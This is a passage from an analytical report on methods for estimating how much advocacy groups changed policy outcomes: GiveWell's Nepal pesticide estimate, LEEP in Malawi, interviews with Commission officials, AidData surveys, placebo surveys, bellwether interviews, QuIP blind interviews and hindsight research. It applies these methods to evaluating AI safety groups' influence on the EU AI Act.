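For Nepal, GiveWell did estimate how much sooner the bans came. It assumed that the Centre had brought them forward by nine years, a number that did not come from Sharma. GiveWell chose ten years as "a reasonable default" for policy change in general, then subtracted one because governments around the world were already moving against highly hazardous pesticides.

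The nine years are also hard to reconcile with the 95%. Taken literally, a claim that Nepal "would not have" banned the products without the Centre means that it never would have, but the cost-effectiveness model assumes that it would have done so nine years later. They are consistent only if the 95% means that Nepal would not have acted at around the time it did.

GiveWell estimated that the two products were involved in about 700 suicides a year. Since many people would switch to other, less dangerous products, it expected the bans to prevent about 380 deaths a year. The total then depends on the acceleration:

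deaths prevented = deaths prevented per year × years brought forward

With GiveWell's nine years, this gives 380 × 9 = 3,420 deaths. If Nepal would have acted after three years, the Centre's contribution falls to 380 × 3 = 1,140. Sharma's account of the baseline gives no reason to prefer either total.

GiveWell also calculated that its first grant had done about 44 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor households. The table simplifies by scaling that figure in proportion to the number of years, but it shows how much the result depends on the number assumed.

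| Years brought forward | Deaths prevented | Value compared with cash transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | about 5 times |
| 3 | 1,140 | about 15 times |
| 9 | 3,420 | 44 times |

By comparison, the confidence figure has little effect on the result. Multiplying by 95% reduces the nine-year total from 3,420 to 3,249, and even 75% would leave 2,565. GiveWell asked an official whether the Centre had mattered and used a default value for how long it had mattered, although the duration had more effect on the result.

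GiveWell's conclusion about the grant is more robust than the death toll. In 2018 it rated its top charities at roughly 4 to 10 times the value of cash. By the same rough scaling, the Nepal grant would pass 10 times if the Centre had brought the bans forward by just over two years. An evaluator could therefore have asked Sharma a much easier question than "how many years?", such as whether the board was likely to take up either product within the next two years.

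There are arguments for both shorter and longer delays. In *How Banning Toxic Pesticides Could Prevent Over 100,000 Deaths per Year* (Gertler, 2026), the Centre's Mark Davis says that international action is phasing out many of the most toxic products and that manufacturers won't work very hard to defend them. That suggests Nepal might have acted fairly soon. But Davis also remembers raising the problem in Guyana 15 years earlier, when he worked for the United Nations, and making no progress, so international concern does not always lead quickly to a ban.

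Shops in Nepal could sell their existing stock for two years, and the country's 2006 ban on methyl parathion took about ten years to show up in suicide rates, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention, May 19, 2021* (2021). Such delays would not by themselves reduce the total benefit. If a later ban would have been just as slow, the Centre still brought the benefits forward by the same number of years, but those years are further in the future.

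Police figures in The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal bans three more pesticides to tackle growing suicide cases* (2024) show that poisoning deaths fell from 1,320 in 2018–19 to 932 in 2022–23. The drop of 388 is close to GiveWell's figure of 380, but the count includes other poisons and there is no comparison country. The drop is some evidence that the bans worked, but it doesn't help establish whether Nepal would have introduced them without the Centre.

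### A guess in Malawi

The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, or LEEP, campaigns against lead in paint and evaluated its own work in Malawi. The country already had a mandatory limit on lead but had never implemented it. In late 2020, LEEP tested the main paint brands on the market, found high levels of lead and took the results to the Malawi Bureau of Standards. The bureau called them a "wake up call" and promised to start monitoring and enforcement. It said it had not enforced the limit before because it did not know local paint contained lead.

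LEEP's evidence is better than GiveWell's in one respect. Officials had indicated in discussions before the study that they would not act without evidence of a problem, so the test results could not have influenced their answer. The bureau's director of testing later confirmed that the bureau had acted because of the study and its contact with LEEP. This adds to the baseline an official's own account of what caused the decision.

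Neither statement gives a date for what would have happened without the project. LEEP's model assumes that enforcement would have begun after nine years without the project and after one year with it, a difference of eight years. LEEP calls the nine years "a guess", because it did not know how long someone else would have taken to test the paint and alert the government. In a later version of the model, LEEP expects a long wait because the bureau had not known about the lead and LEEP knew of no other organisation working on the problem in Malawi. These are good reasons to think that the delay would have been more than a few months, but they do not show whether it would have been four years or nine.

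The bureau itself might have tested the paint. It had laboratories and already audited paint samples, so an interviewer could have asked whether it had ever tested one for lead or planned to. The bureau also had a reason to say it hadn't known about the lead, since ignorance is a better excuse for an unenforced rule than neglect. Officials gave this explanation to LEEP, which was offering continued help, so courtesy may also have affected their answers.

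LEEP did show how its estimate changes if its guess is wrong. In the later version, preventing the loss of one healthy year of life costs $14 if the project brought the policy change forward by eight years, $21 if by four and $12 if by 12. Halving the years does not double the cost, partly because the model also counts fewer years of government spending on enforcement. The estimate depends more on the share of lead exposure that comes from paint. LEEP assumed 20%, and at 5% the cost rises to $48. For Malawi, better data on paint would have improved the estimate more than a better interview about what would have happened without the project.

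### When many groups press for the same thing

An official's account of the baseline is most useful when, as in both countries, one organisation brought officials a fact they lacked and few others were working on the problem. If the board did not have the data and nobody else was collecting it, "we would not have acted yet" is a fairly small inference. GiveWell had warned in 2018 that attribution would be harder for policies with several players, and this proved true in India.

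AI policy in Brussels looks more like the India case, because the Future of Life Institute was not alone in warning about general-purpose AI in 2021. If a French official now said that nobody in the ministry had noticed the gap in the Commission's proposal until the institute's paper arrived, that would be a valuable baseline. But without the paper, the official might have read the same point in someone else's submission a week later. An interviewer should ask who else raised it, when the official would have seen their version, and whether the ministry would have taken it as seriously.

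A default of nine years would be hard to defend here. Counted from France's proposal in May 2022, it implies that the EU would otherwise have left general-purpose AI out of its rules until 2031, but Parliament adopted its own regime only 13 months after that proposal. Even 13 months may overstate the acceleration. Both proposals fed into the same Act, so without France's, the duties might have started on the same day with a different text. Nine years would also be hard to defend for South Korea, which opened its AI Safety Institute a year after Britain and the United States announced theirs. Crediting a local group with nine years would imply that South Korea would otherwise have waited until 2033.

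An AI safety group could still produce a case like Nepal's. If the group tested a model, found a danger officials had not known about and was the first to show them the results, the officials could say what they had believed before and what they did next. Emails and drafts could confirm the dates. The interviewer would then need to ask whether a company, a government institute or another group was already running the same test, and when its results were due.

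## Structured interviews with European Commission officials

In *Explaining why public officials perceive interest groups as influential*, Albareda, Braun and Fraussen (2023) asked 30 European Commission officials the same question about every interest group that the officials considered important to a law they had worked on. Their answers can therefore be compared across groups. In Nepal and Malawi, evaluators asked a few officials about one organisation each, so nobody knows whether those officials would have given other organisations as much credit. The laws in the Commission study date from 2015 and 2016 and cover fields such as finance, health and farming, but the officials did much the same job as those who later wrote the first draft of the AI Act.

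### Which groups received a rating

The researchers started with 127 laws that the EU had passed by its ordinary procedure, in which the Commission proposes a text and Parliament and the Council amend and adopt it. They removed laws that only distributed resources, dealt with the EU's internal affairs, restated older rules or fell outside six policy areas, which left 64. They invited the official in charge of each law, usually a senior policy officer or the head of a unit, to an interview and got usable answers on 28.

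Each official first named the key actors in developing the proposal. The interviewer then asked, "to what extent were stakeholders mentioned decisive for the final policy outcome?" Officials could answer "not at all", "to some extent" or "to a large extent". They gave 103 ratings to 75 different groups, because some groups came up for more than one law. They rated 8% of the groups as not decisive, 60% as decisive to some extent and 32% to a large extent.

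The 92% covers only the stakeholders the official named. On average, 98 stakeholders took part in the consultations on each law, and the official named fewer than four. The rest received no rating, and they presumably include most of the groups that made no difference, so 92% is not the success rate of lobbying as a whole.

This matters when an evaluator asks about an AI safety group by name. An official who would never have thought of the group might still answer "to some extent" out of politeness, and that answer would not be comparable with one from the Commission study. The evaluator could avoid this problem by first asking who mattered and seeing whether the official mentions the group. Even if the official doesn't, the group may still have had influence, because its idea may have reached the official through a colleague or a larger organisation.

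The 8% is a good sign for the method. It represents about eight cases in which an official called a group a key actor and then said it had not been decisive at all. Some officials can evidently distinguish a group that was prominent in the discussions from one that affected the result.

The interviewers asked about the final outcome, but most of the officials had worked on the early stage, before the proposal went to Parliament and the Council. The researchers argue that the officials knew the issues and the groups' positions well enough to judge. That might be true for a law that changed little after the Commission proposed it, but it would not be for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI, which were not in the Commission's proposal.

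### What earned a high rating

Officials also chose from nine reasons to explain why they had dealt with each group. Three concerned the group's analytical capacity, such as offering expertise or having provided good advice before. Three concerned its political capacity, such as an ability to mobilise public support. The last three concerned what the researchers call "policy insiderness", meaning whether the group was a familiar partner, a regular partner or one of the few available.

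Groups with more analytical capacity received higher ratings. In the study's statistical model, each additional analytical reason multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 11, and each additional political reason by about 3.6. The direction of the effect is clear, but with only 103 ratings these figures are very imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere between 3 and 42. The study found no clear difference between the ratings of business groups and citizen groups, so there is no sign that officials rate non-profits lower.

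Familiarity was the most common reason for dealing with a group, but overall it had no clear connection with the rating. Its role did seem to change with the number of stakeholders involved. In the half of the laws that attracted fewer stakeholders, more familiar groups tended to receive lower ratings, with a coefficient of −2.19. For the laws that attracted more, the model adds 2.14 to that figure:

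effect of familiarity on crowded laws = −2.19 + 2.14 = −0.05

The researchers conclude that officials see familiar groups as more influential when many stakeholders are involved, perhaps because officials with too much to read rely on people they trust. Their coefficients support a weaker claim, that familiar groups were seen as less influential than others on laws with few stakeholders and almost equally influential on laws with many. Even this difference is uncertain, because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

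This is mildly reassuring for evaluators. The AI Act and its Code of Practice both attracted many lobbyists, and if officials simply gave high ratings to the lobbyists they met most often, familiarity should have raised the ratings for both.

The finding about analytical capacity is harder to interpret because each official gave both the reasons for working with a group and its rating in the same interview. An official who admired a group might have chosen more reasons and also called it more decisive. Kai Zenner, for example, praised the Future of Life Institute's "legal and technical expertise", which this study counts as analytical capacity. An official with that opinion would probably rate the group highly, even if he couldn't point to a sentence it had changed.

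### Agreement between officials and lobbyists

To check the officials' answers, the researchers also interviewed 41 representatives of interest groups involved in the same laws. Officials and representatives gave the same score in 31 of the 43 cases that could be compared (72%), which the researchers took as confirmation that the measure was valid.

With only three possible answers, however, two people will often agree by luck. Suppose that both sides chose their answers at random, but in the proportions that officials used across all 103 ratings. They would both say "not at all" in 0.08 × 0.08 of cases, and so on for the other two answers:

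chance agreement = 0.08² + 0.60² + 0.32² ≈ 0.47

They would therefore agree about 47% of the time without knowing anything about the groups. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance, so that 0 means no better than luck and 1 means perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.72 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.47

It is a coincidence that both results are 0.47. The calculation is illustrative because it assumes that both sides' answers in the 43 cases followed the split for the full set of ratings. This assumption makes little difference, since working backwards from the study's averages for those cases gives a chance agreement of about 48% and a kappa of about 0.46. The researchers' own statistic, an intraclass correlation that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.56, which they describe as fair to good.

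The two sides agreed moderately well and differed by only a single step in each of their 12 disagreements. Representatives gave an average score of 2.54 out of 3 and officials gave 2.35, which implies that representatives gave the higher score in about ten of the 12. The study describes these as ratings of other groups, so boasting is not the obvious explanation. The gap fits the idea that officials are reluctant to credit outsiders, but it is small.

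A more serious weakness is that the check barely tested the lowest answer. Judging by the published averages, an official answered "not at all" in only one of the 43 cases, and the lobbyists in that case answered "to some extent". The comparison is evidence that the two sides can tell some influence from a lot of it, but one case is too few to show whether they would recognise a group that had none, which an evaluator also needs to know.

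Officials and lobbyists can also agree because they attend the same events and read the same newspapers. In November 2022, anyone in Brussels who followed AI policy could have read in Politico that the Future of Life Institute had been effective. If an official and a rival lobbyist both called the group decisive a year later, the evaluator might count them as independent witnesses when both were repeating that article. Agreement is stronger evidence when each person draws on their own knowledge. The official might remember what the draft contained before the group's paper arrived, and a company's lobbyist might remember losing the argument over that passage.

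### Why "decisive" is not yet a counterfactual

An official might rate two groups that gave the same warning as decisive "to a large extent", even though neither had any counterfactual impact on its own. An official might also underrate a small group that noticed a loophole everyone else had missed, remembering the group as a minor contributor to a long law even though the loophole would still be there without its help.

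Albareda and colleagues studied whose voice officials thought had counted more, which in Dür's terms is attributed influence. They acknowledge that this does not capture actual influence, and they did not claim to measure the counterfactual.

Their scale also doesn't measure what the group changed. "To a large extent" could even mean that the group had persuaded the official to weaken the text. An evaluator who borrowed the question would also need to ask, at least, what the proposal would have contained if this group had not taken part and who else was asking for the same thing.

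It would also help to ask whether the official or the group made the first approach. *When and why high civil servants demand information from interest groups* (Capano and Pritoni, 2024) surveyed senior officials in Greece, Italy and Portugal about the information they seek out. An official who went looking for a technical assessment would probably have called another group if the first had been unavailable. If a group brought up a problem the official had not been looking for, it is less clear that someone else would have raised it instead.

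### Larger surveys of officials

AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary, has collected a much larger set of ratings. *Listening to Leaders 2025* (Custer, Horigoshi and colleagues, 2025) reports on four surveys between 2014 and 2024, with more than 20,000 responses from people who make or shape policy in low- and middle-income countries. Each respondent thought of a policy initiative they had worked on and selected the foreign governments and international organisations that had given advice or assistance. They then rated how much each one had influenced the decision to pursue the initiative, from "not at all influential" to "very influential".

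In 2024, an average of 72.4% of the respondents who had worked with a given organisation called it quite or very influential. The share ranged from 55.1% for Brazil to 92.1% for the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

These scores have the same selection problem as the Commission's, because respondents rated only the organisations they had already said had helped them. The list included no placebo organisation, so we can't tell how much of Brazil's 55% a donor with no influence would also have received. The scores are also a poor benchmark for AI safety groups because many of these donors bring money as well as advice.

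Some evidence suggests that the ratings reflect real events. *Aid Management, Trust, and Development Policy Influence*, an article based on the 2014 survey, cites two studies that compared officials' ratings with independent measures of reform. For both the World Bank and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, higher ratings went with more reform. Officials were therefore not answering at random, but the same pattern would appear if governments had reformed for their own reasons and officials had then credited whichever donor was present.

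The article's main finding is that officials gave higher influence ratings to donors that sent their money through the government's own financial systems. The article argues that donors gain influence by showing trust. Courtesy bias could also explain the finding, since officials may have been kinder when rating donors that trusted them. An AI safety group that is pleasant to work with could get higher ratings for the same reason.

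The 2024 questionnaire asks how influential each donor was and, separately, whether that influence was positive or negative. *Thematic Evaluation of the UK's Influence on Development Leaders, 2014-2024* (Horigoshi, Mathew and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both questions. Evaluators should also ask the two questions separately. This would let a critic such as Gabriele Mazzini say that a group had a great deal of influence and that he regretted it. It would also help to identify respondents who call a group influential only because they approve of it.

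In 2024 AidData reached about 49,000 people by email, but only 3,250 (6.6%) took part. About 41% of those were government officials, and the rest included staff of non-profits, companies, universities and the donors' own local offices. In the 2020 survey, which *Aid Reimagined* (Custer, Horigoshi and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail, about 15% of the non-profit staff who received an invitation responded, compared with 8% of government officials and 3% of members of parliament. AidData sent a randomly chosen group an email a week in advance, and this group was more likely to respond.

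AidData gives extra weight to answers from groups that responded less often, based on characteristics such as country, gender and type of employer. This weighting cannot correct for a difference in attitude. If officials who enjoyed working with a donor were more willing to fill in a half-hour survey about donors, the average score would still be too high.

Personal interviews had a much higher response rate. For the evaluation of British influence commissioned by the UK's foreign ministry, AidData approached 235 people in six countries and completed 109 interviews, or 46%. The Commission study's proportion was similar, at 28 of 64 laws. An evaluator of AI safety groups would have little choice but to interview, because there are so few relevant officials. AidData does not publish a score based on fewer than 30 ratings, and an AI safety group may not have dealt with 30 officials on any one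 law.

The British interviews also came close to asking a counterfactual question. The interviewers asked how influential the UK was "seen to be" and for an example of a policy priority it had shaped. They then asked what had made the UK influential and what it could have done to have more influence. The script had no question about what the government would have done without the UK. One more question would have been enough to find out, since the interviewee had already described a specific case.

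### A standing panel

Evaluators could save time if a group of policymakers had already agreed to answer researchers' questions. The Policymakers Lab at the University of Warwick, run by Mattie Toma, maintains such a panel for online surveys of less than 15 minutes. In April 2025, GiveWell recommended a $13,580 grant to pay for 15% of Toma's time over four months, so that she could recruit policymakers from low-income countries (GiveWell, *University of Warwick*, 2025). GiveWell wanted their opinions on its grantmaking, including how to weigh extra income against lives saved.

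GiveWell put the chance of recruiting at least ten policymakers from low- and middle-income countries by August at 60%, and of recruiting 30 at only 20%. It also worried that recruits might not answer online surveys. Every survey would need ethics approval first, which would rule out quick questions about an urgent decision.

The panel's members at the time came from 12 countries, including Belgium and France but not Japan or South Korea. Few of them are likely to have worked on the AI Act, and the rest could say nothing useful about who influenced it, but they could help an evaluator test the questions. If half the panel took "decisive" to mean "necessary" and the other half "helpful", the evaluator could change the wording before interviewing one of the few people who negotiated the law.

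According to GiveWell's account of the grant, another funder, Open Philanthropy, said there was a 75% chance it would have made the same grant if it had received the proposal. On the Commission study's scale, GiveWell was surely decisive "to a large extent", since it recommended the whole amount. But if Open Philanthropy's estimate was right and the proposal would have reached it, GiveWell raised the chance of the grant by only 25 percentage points.

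## Placebo surveys and blind interviews

Officials may credit an organisation with some influence even when it had none. Grover Whitehurst of the Brookings Institution and David Stuit of Basis Policy Research measured this by adding a placebo organisation to their surveys about education bills in three states. The placebo averaged 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 7, so a middling score is weak evidence that a real group mattered. Other evaluators try to avoid polite answers by not telling interviewees which policy or organisation they are studying.

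### How the placebo survey works

Whitehurst and Stuit (2014), in *Survey with Placebo*, describe five steps. The evaluator chooses a particular decision, such as the passage of a bill, and waits until the outcome is known. Legislators and other insiders then rate how much each of several groups influenced that outcome. The list includes one organisation that had nothing to do with it. Finally, the evaluator compares each group's average with the placebo's:

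influence score = group's average rating − placebo's average rating

The placebo is supposed to supply the zero point that AidData's surveys lacked.

The researchers tried the method on two bills about school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schools, and one about charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy*, report these response rates:

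| State | Bill and outcome | Responses | Legislators responding | Insiders responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Vouchers, passed in 2012 | 72 of 194 (37%) | 20% | 83% |
| Tennessee | Vouchers, withdrawn in 2014 | 77 of 250 (31%) | 17% | 44% |
| North Carolina | Charter schools, passed in weaker form in 2013 | 78 of 263 (30%) | 23% | 40% |

The "political insiders" included lobbyists, policy analysts and leaders of advocacy groups. They supplied 140 of the 227 responses, so most of the evidence comes from people who had no vote. *Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy* (Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues, 2013) reports that some Louisiana legislators worried that opponents would use the results against them. The state's highest court had just ruled the voucher programme's funding unconstitutional, and one legislator asked the researchers whether they knew the bill had been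 "thrown out".

### What the placebo scored

The placebo's average ranged from 1.73 to 2.54 across the three states. Suppose that in a similar survey an AI safety group averaged 4, the middle of the scale, and the placebo averaged 2.26. The placebo's score marks zero influence, so the group is only 1.74 points above zero influence out of a possible 4.74, or a little over a third of the way up. A group that averaged 3 would be less than a sixth of the way up.

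Some of the placebo's score probably came from courtesy, and some came from guessing. In the longer version of the Louisiana survey, respondents rated each group's tactics separately. They gave the placebo 3.1 for personal communication and 2.4 for grassroots campaigning, although it had done neither. They rated the real groups' tactics in a similar order, which suggests that they relied on general beliefs about which kinds of lobbying work.

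The Tennessee questionnaire had no "don't know" option beside the groups' names, so anyone who hadn't heard of the placebo had to guess or leave it blank. The published averages cover only the 181 people who rated every group, so they exclude anyone who skipped the placebo but include people who guessed.

Whitehurst and Stuit's team also suspected that respondents avoided extreme scores, but in Louisiana the format caused part of this. According to the technical appendix to the Brookings Institution's *Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy*, people filling in the long version sorted 42 cards into seven piles of limited size. The limit may have stopped them from putting all six of the placebo's cards at the bottom. People filling in the short version ranked the seven organisations from 1 to 7, so someone who thought the teachers' union had failed completely might have ranked it last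 and put the placebo above it.

Both formats also forced the seven organisations to average about 4. Respondents had to spread the real groups along the scale even if none of them had affected the bill. The Louisiana scores therefore show which groups people considered more influential, but not how much influence any of them had. The researchers removed this restriction in Tennessee and North Carolina, where respondents could give every group a 1. The placebo still averaged 1.73 in one of those states and about 2.5 in the other, so the format was not the only reason it scored above 1.

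Subtracting the placebo's score is only a rough correction, because courtesy, guessing and caution all affect that score. Officials who know a group well have less need to guess, so the subtraction may remove too much. But they may also be kinder to people they have met than to an unfamiliar name, in which case it removes too little.

A real group may also outscore an invented one because of its reputation. Louisiana's teachers' union and its school boards association both opposed the voucher bill and lost, yet each scored 0.6 points above the placebo. They may have won over some legislators, or respondents may have assumed that well-known organisations must have had some effect. The method can still produce a null result, as in North Carolina, where respondents rated the opponents of the charter schools bill no higher than the placebo for influence on its content.

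### Winners, losers and a powerful governor

In Louisiana and North Carolina, where the bills passed, groups that had supported them scored well above groups that had opposed them. In Tennessee, where the bill failed, the two sides' overall scores did not differ significantly, but opponents scored higher for their influence on whether legislators supported or opposed the bill. Whitehurst and colleagues see this as evidence that the survey works, since winners ought to have had more influence than losers. But the same pattern would appear if respondents had remembered who won and inferred influence from that.

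In Louisiana, the state's business association had the highest score, 2.7 points above the placebo. But interviewees most often named Governor Bobby Jindal as the central figure, and one organisation's leader said the bill passed because Jindal wanted it to. Whitehurst and colleagues concluded that the advocacy groups almost certainly influenced votes but may not have been decisive. The association could therefore have been the most influential group even if the bill would have passed without it.

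The two reports differ on whether respondents favour their own side. The 2013 report found that they did. Supporters of the Louisiana bill rated the groups that had backed it 0.7 points higher than opponents did, and opponents rated the groups that had opposed it 0.9 points higher than supporters did. The 2015 report found almost no such bias. The only significant gap was in Tennessee, where supporters of the failed bill gave the losing groups more credit than opponents did.

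However, both reports use the same Louisiana answers, from 45 supporters and ten opponents, and only the 2013 report calls the gaps significant. Ten opponents are too few to establish whether the two groups' ratings differ, so an evaluator of AI safety groups should not assume that supporters and critics of the AI Act would give the same ratings.

Averages can also hide influence that only a few people saw. One pro-voucher group in Louisiana concentrated on Black legislators, and legislators as a whole rated it 1.2 points lower than insiders did. Another had changed its name, and its representative suspected being better known to legislators than the organisation was. An AI safety group that persuaded the one French official who drafted the 2022 proposal might likewise get a low average rating from everyone else in Brussels.

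The researchers' follow-up interviews produced more specific evidence. A Tennessee legislator recalled that a group had brought a supporter to his office to win him over. He found that the visitor knew little about the bill, and he continued to oppose it. His account is more useful to an evaluator than a low rating because it describes a particular attempt at persuasion and why it failed.

### Could it work in Brussels?

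A survey needs enough respondents to give a stable average, and few officials worked closely on the general-purpose AI rules. In the short version of the Louisiana survey, 37 people gave the placebo an average of 2.37, with a standard error of 0.27. The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if the researchers repeated the survey with different people. If officials varied as much as those respondents, the figure for ten officials would be:

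standard error = 0.27 × √(37 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.52

With so few people, the placebo's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.5. An AI safety group that averages 3.5 might therefore have well above zero influence or score no better than the placebo.

The officials might also realise that an organisation is invented. A state legislator hears from hundreds of organisations and could easily mistake an invented one for a real one, but someone who spent two years negotiating AI rules probably knows every AI safety group with a Brussels office. An official who spots the invented name might give it a 1 to show that they noticed. They might also warn their colleagues or stop taking the survey seriously.

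A real group that had no part in the decision would be harder to spot as a placebo. The American researchers came close to this with a placebo called Road to Educational Achievement, or REACH, a shortened version of the name of a real Pennsylvania group that was not involved in any of the three states. In Brussels, an evaluator could use a respected AI safety group that had worked only on American policy, after checking its consultation responses and asking its staff about any contact with EU officials. A group founded after negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023 would be safer still, because it could not have influenced the text.

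Using a well-known but uninvolved group as a placebo would also help to measure how much credit officials give for reputation alone. If they gave that group a 4 and the Future of Life Institute a 4.5, the institute's score would look much less impressive than if an invented group had received a 2. With so few officials, the evaluator might learn more by asking for an example of what each group changed than by comparing scores. An official who credits the uninvolved group but can't name anything it changed may be just as vague about the others.

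### Bellwether interviews

In a bellwether interview, the interviewer withholds the topic for the first few minutes. The Harvard Family Research Project developed the method to find out whether an issue was gaining attention among influential people. Its interviewees, or "bellwethers", were legislators, journalists, business leaders and others whose jobs required them to follow many areas of policy.

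In *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, Coffman and Reed advise that at least half of the interviewees should have no special connection to the issue. If these people know about the issue, they are more likely to have learned of it from advocates than from their own work. The interviewer tells all interviewees the general area in advance but not the specific policy. The interviewer first asks what they think is important, then asks about the policy itself, its main supporters and opponents, and its chances over the next five years.

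The project first used the method to evaluate a campaign for universal preschool in California, which the David and Lucile Packard Foundation was funding. Interviewees knew only that the conversation would be about education policy for children. The opening question was broader, asking for the three issues at the top of California's policy agenda, so anyone who answered "preschool" did so without the interviewer suggesting it. Evaluators interviewed 40 people in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, when they added local leaders.

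*Preschool for California's Children* (Coffman, Weiss and colleagues, 2009) concluded that advocates had established preschool on the state's agenda. But in 2006, between the interviews in 2005 and 2008, Californians voted on a tax to fund preschool for every four-year-old. The measure failed but attracted national attention, according to the Foundation for Child Development's *On The Cusp in CA* (2016). If more people mentioned preschool in the second round of interviews, the ballot measure might have been the reason. The grants being evaluated might also have helped get the measure onto the ballot, and the interviews alone could not separate these explanations.

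The campaign's goal was preschool for all three- and four-year-olds by 2013. California did not create its universal programme until 2021, after a new governor had made preschool a priority, according to the Packard Foundation (2024). The programme gradually expanded an existing school grade for four-year-olds. Having preschool on the agenda in 2009 may have helped, but the programme came 12 years later.

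An evaluator could have invited officials in Brussels to talk about digital policy in early 2021 and again in mid-2022. If more of them had raised general-purpose AI in the second round, and had named the Future of Life Institute as one of its main advocates, that would have been good evidence that the institute had drawn attention to the gap. A second round in 2023 would have been much harder to interpret because ChatGPT had made the subject famous by then. It is too late to do this for the AI Act, but an evaluator in Seoul or Tokyo could hold a first round before a group begins its next campaign.

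Tracking a second AI issue that the group was not working on would help. If both issues rose equally, general interest in AI would be the likely cause. If only the group's issue rose, the group would have a stronger claim to have caused the increase, though a competitor or a news story could still explain the difference.

This method is less useful for learning why a sentence in a law changed. The specialists who drafted it know why, but they would guess the subject as soon as they received the invitation. A telecoms official might not guess, but would also know much less about the drafts.

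### The Qualitative Impact Protocol

Researchers at the University of Bath developed the Qualitative Impact Protocol (QuIP), which hides the organisation instead of the topic. They designed it to evaluate aid projects and tested it in Ethiopia and Malawi. BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative impact assessment protocol* says their social enterprise had used it in more than 80 studies by February 2024.

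Copestake, Morsink and Remnant (2019), in *Attributing Development Impact*, explain how blind interviews work. A typical study has 24 interviews and four focus groups. The interviewers don't know which project they are evaluating or who is paying for the study, so they can't reveal either to the people they interview. The researchers call this "double blindfolding" rather than "blinding" because people can take a blindfold off.

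An interviewer asks what has changed in some part of a person's life, such as income or food, and then keeps asking why. The questions must be vague enough not to reveal which project is being studied, but specific enough that it would be surprising if a participant in the project never mentioned it. Someone who did not conduct the interviews then classifies each explanation by whether it names the project, only describes a change the project was meant to cause, or points to something else.

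The aid charity Tearfund used QuIP in Uganda to evaluate a programme that encourages churches and their neighbours to organise their own development. More than half of the respondents credited the programme with improving their lives, although the interviewers had not mentioned it. Unprompted credit is more convincing than agreement with a direct question, but it doesn't show how large the improvement was, which QuIP isn't designed to measure.

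The interviewer also does not need to ask what would have happened without the project. Copestake and colleagues argue that causal explanations already imply a comparison. An official who says "we added the duty because a member state insisted" implies that the duty might not have been added otherwise. But the official may not have considered whether another member state would have insisted a month later.

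Nobody appears to have published a comparison of blindfolded and informed answers to QuIP questions, so it is unclear how much bias the blindfold removes. The closest experiment, described by Medical Xpress (2016), had nearly 350 participants. Some watched a video of a crime, and others interviewed them about it. Some interviewers had read a summary beforehand, which was sometimes wrong, and others knew nothing about it.

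The interviewers who knew nothing were more likely to begin with a question that did not suggest an answer, and they included more details in their reports. Those given an accurate summary stopped before they had collected everything. An evaluator who already believes that an AI safety group shaped a law might likewise stop once an official agrees, without asking who else had proposed the same thing. The experiment supports using uninformed interviewers, but it tested memory of a video, and the witnesses had no reason to flatter anyone, so it can't show how much courtesy bias a blind interview would remove.

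An interviewer in Brussels who didn't know how the Council's draft of the AI Act differed from Parliament's would miss important answers. It would be better to hire someone who knows the Act well but doesn't know which group the client is evaluating. That person could ask what changed in a draft and why, then ask the same questions about every group the official mentions. The official might still guess that a funder of AI safety groups was paying, but would find it harder to know which group to praise.

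If an official didn't mention a group in a blind interview, the omission would be hard to interpret. BetterEvaluation warns that QuIP does not suit cases where the outcome is marginal to respondents or where they don't clearly understand why it happened. The testing duty mattered to the officials who drafted it, but one group's memo may have been marginal to them. An official could explain the duty for an hour without mentioning a memo that had supplied a crucial sentence.

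QuIP allows for a second stage, in which researchers remove the blindfold and discuss their findings with the people involved. *Managing relationships in qualitative impact evaluation*, which reflects on the pilots in Ethiopia and Malawi, treats this as a check on the earlier evidence. An evaluator of an AI safety group could name the group near the end of the interview and ask about it directly. If an official then remembered a particular paragraph and who had sent it, the name had probably prompted a real memory, but if the official only became more complimentary, courtesy would be more likely. This check could be especially useful in Tokyo or Seoul if officials there are reluctant to criticise a group in front of its representatives.

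### Is it fair to deceive officials?

Copestake and colleagues acknowledge that being less than fully open about an interview's purpose is ethically contentious. They argue that blindfolding makes the answers more credible, and therefore more useful, as it does in medical trials. They add that respondents must consent, interviewers must not have to withhold anything they know, and nobody should risk harm or retaliation by taking part.

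Those conditions suit an interviewer who doesn't know the client's name, but would rule out one who knows it and pretends not to. An invented organisation goes further than either, because the evaluator leads officials to believe something false. Using a real but uninvolved group reduces the deception. Telling officials that some listed groups may have played no part would reduce it further, and might also make them more comfortable choosing the lowest score.

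The potential harm to officials is mostly political. A journalist could make an official look foolish for crediting a group that never existed, and with only ten respondents it might be easy to work out who had done so. Before discussing confidential negotiations, an official might also want to know that a funder of advocacy is paying for the study. If the evaluator hides this until afterwards, the official can't consider it when deciding whether to take the meeting.

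A reasonable compromise would be to tell officials at the start that the study concerns outside influence on AI policy, who is funding it, and that the interviewer will withhold some details until the end. This would make the blinding less effective, particularly if the funder supports only one or two groups. After the interview, the interviewer should tell officials which group was being evaluated and whether the list contained a placebo, and let them withdraw their answers.

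## Experiments on hindsight and judgements of what would have happened

An evaluator can hide from an official which group a study is about, but the official will still know that the law passed. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) found that knowing an outcome changes how people judge the past, mostly without their noticing. Later researchers have studied how experts judge alternative histories and whether people can estimate what they would have been like without a programme. None of these experiments involved officials judging how lobbying affected a law, but they suggest which answers an evaluator should doubt.

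### Students and an unfamiliar war

Fischhoff gave students a 150-word passage about an event they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, who were few but fighting in their own mountains. The students estimated the chances of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Some students received only the passage. The rest also read a last sentence claiming that one of the four outcomes had happened, and for most of them that claim was false.

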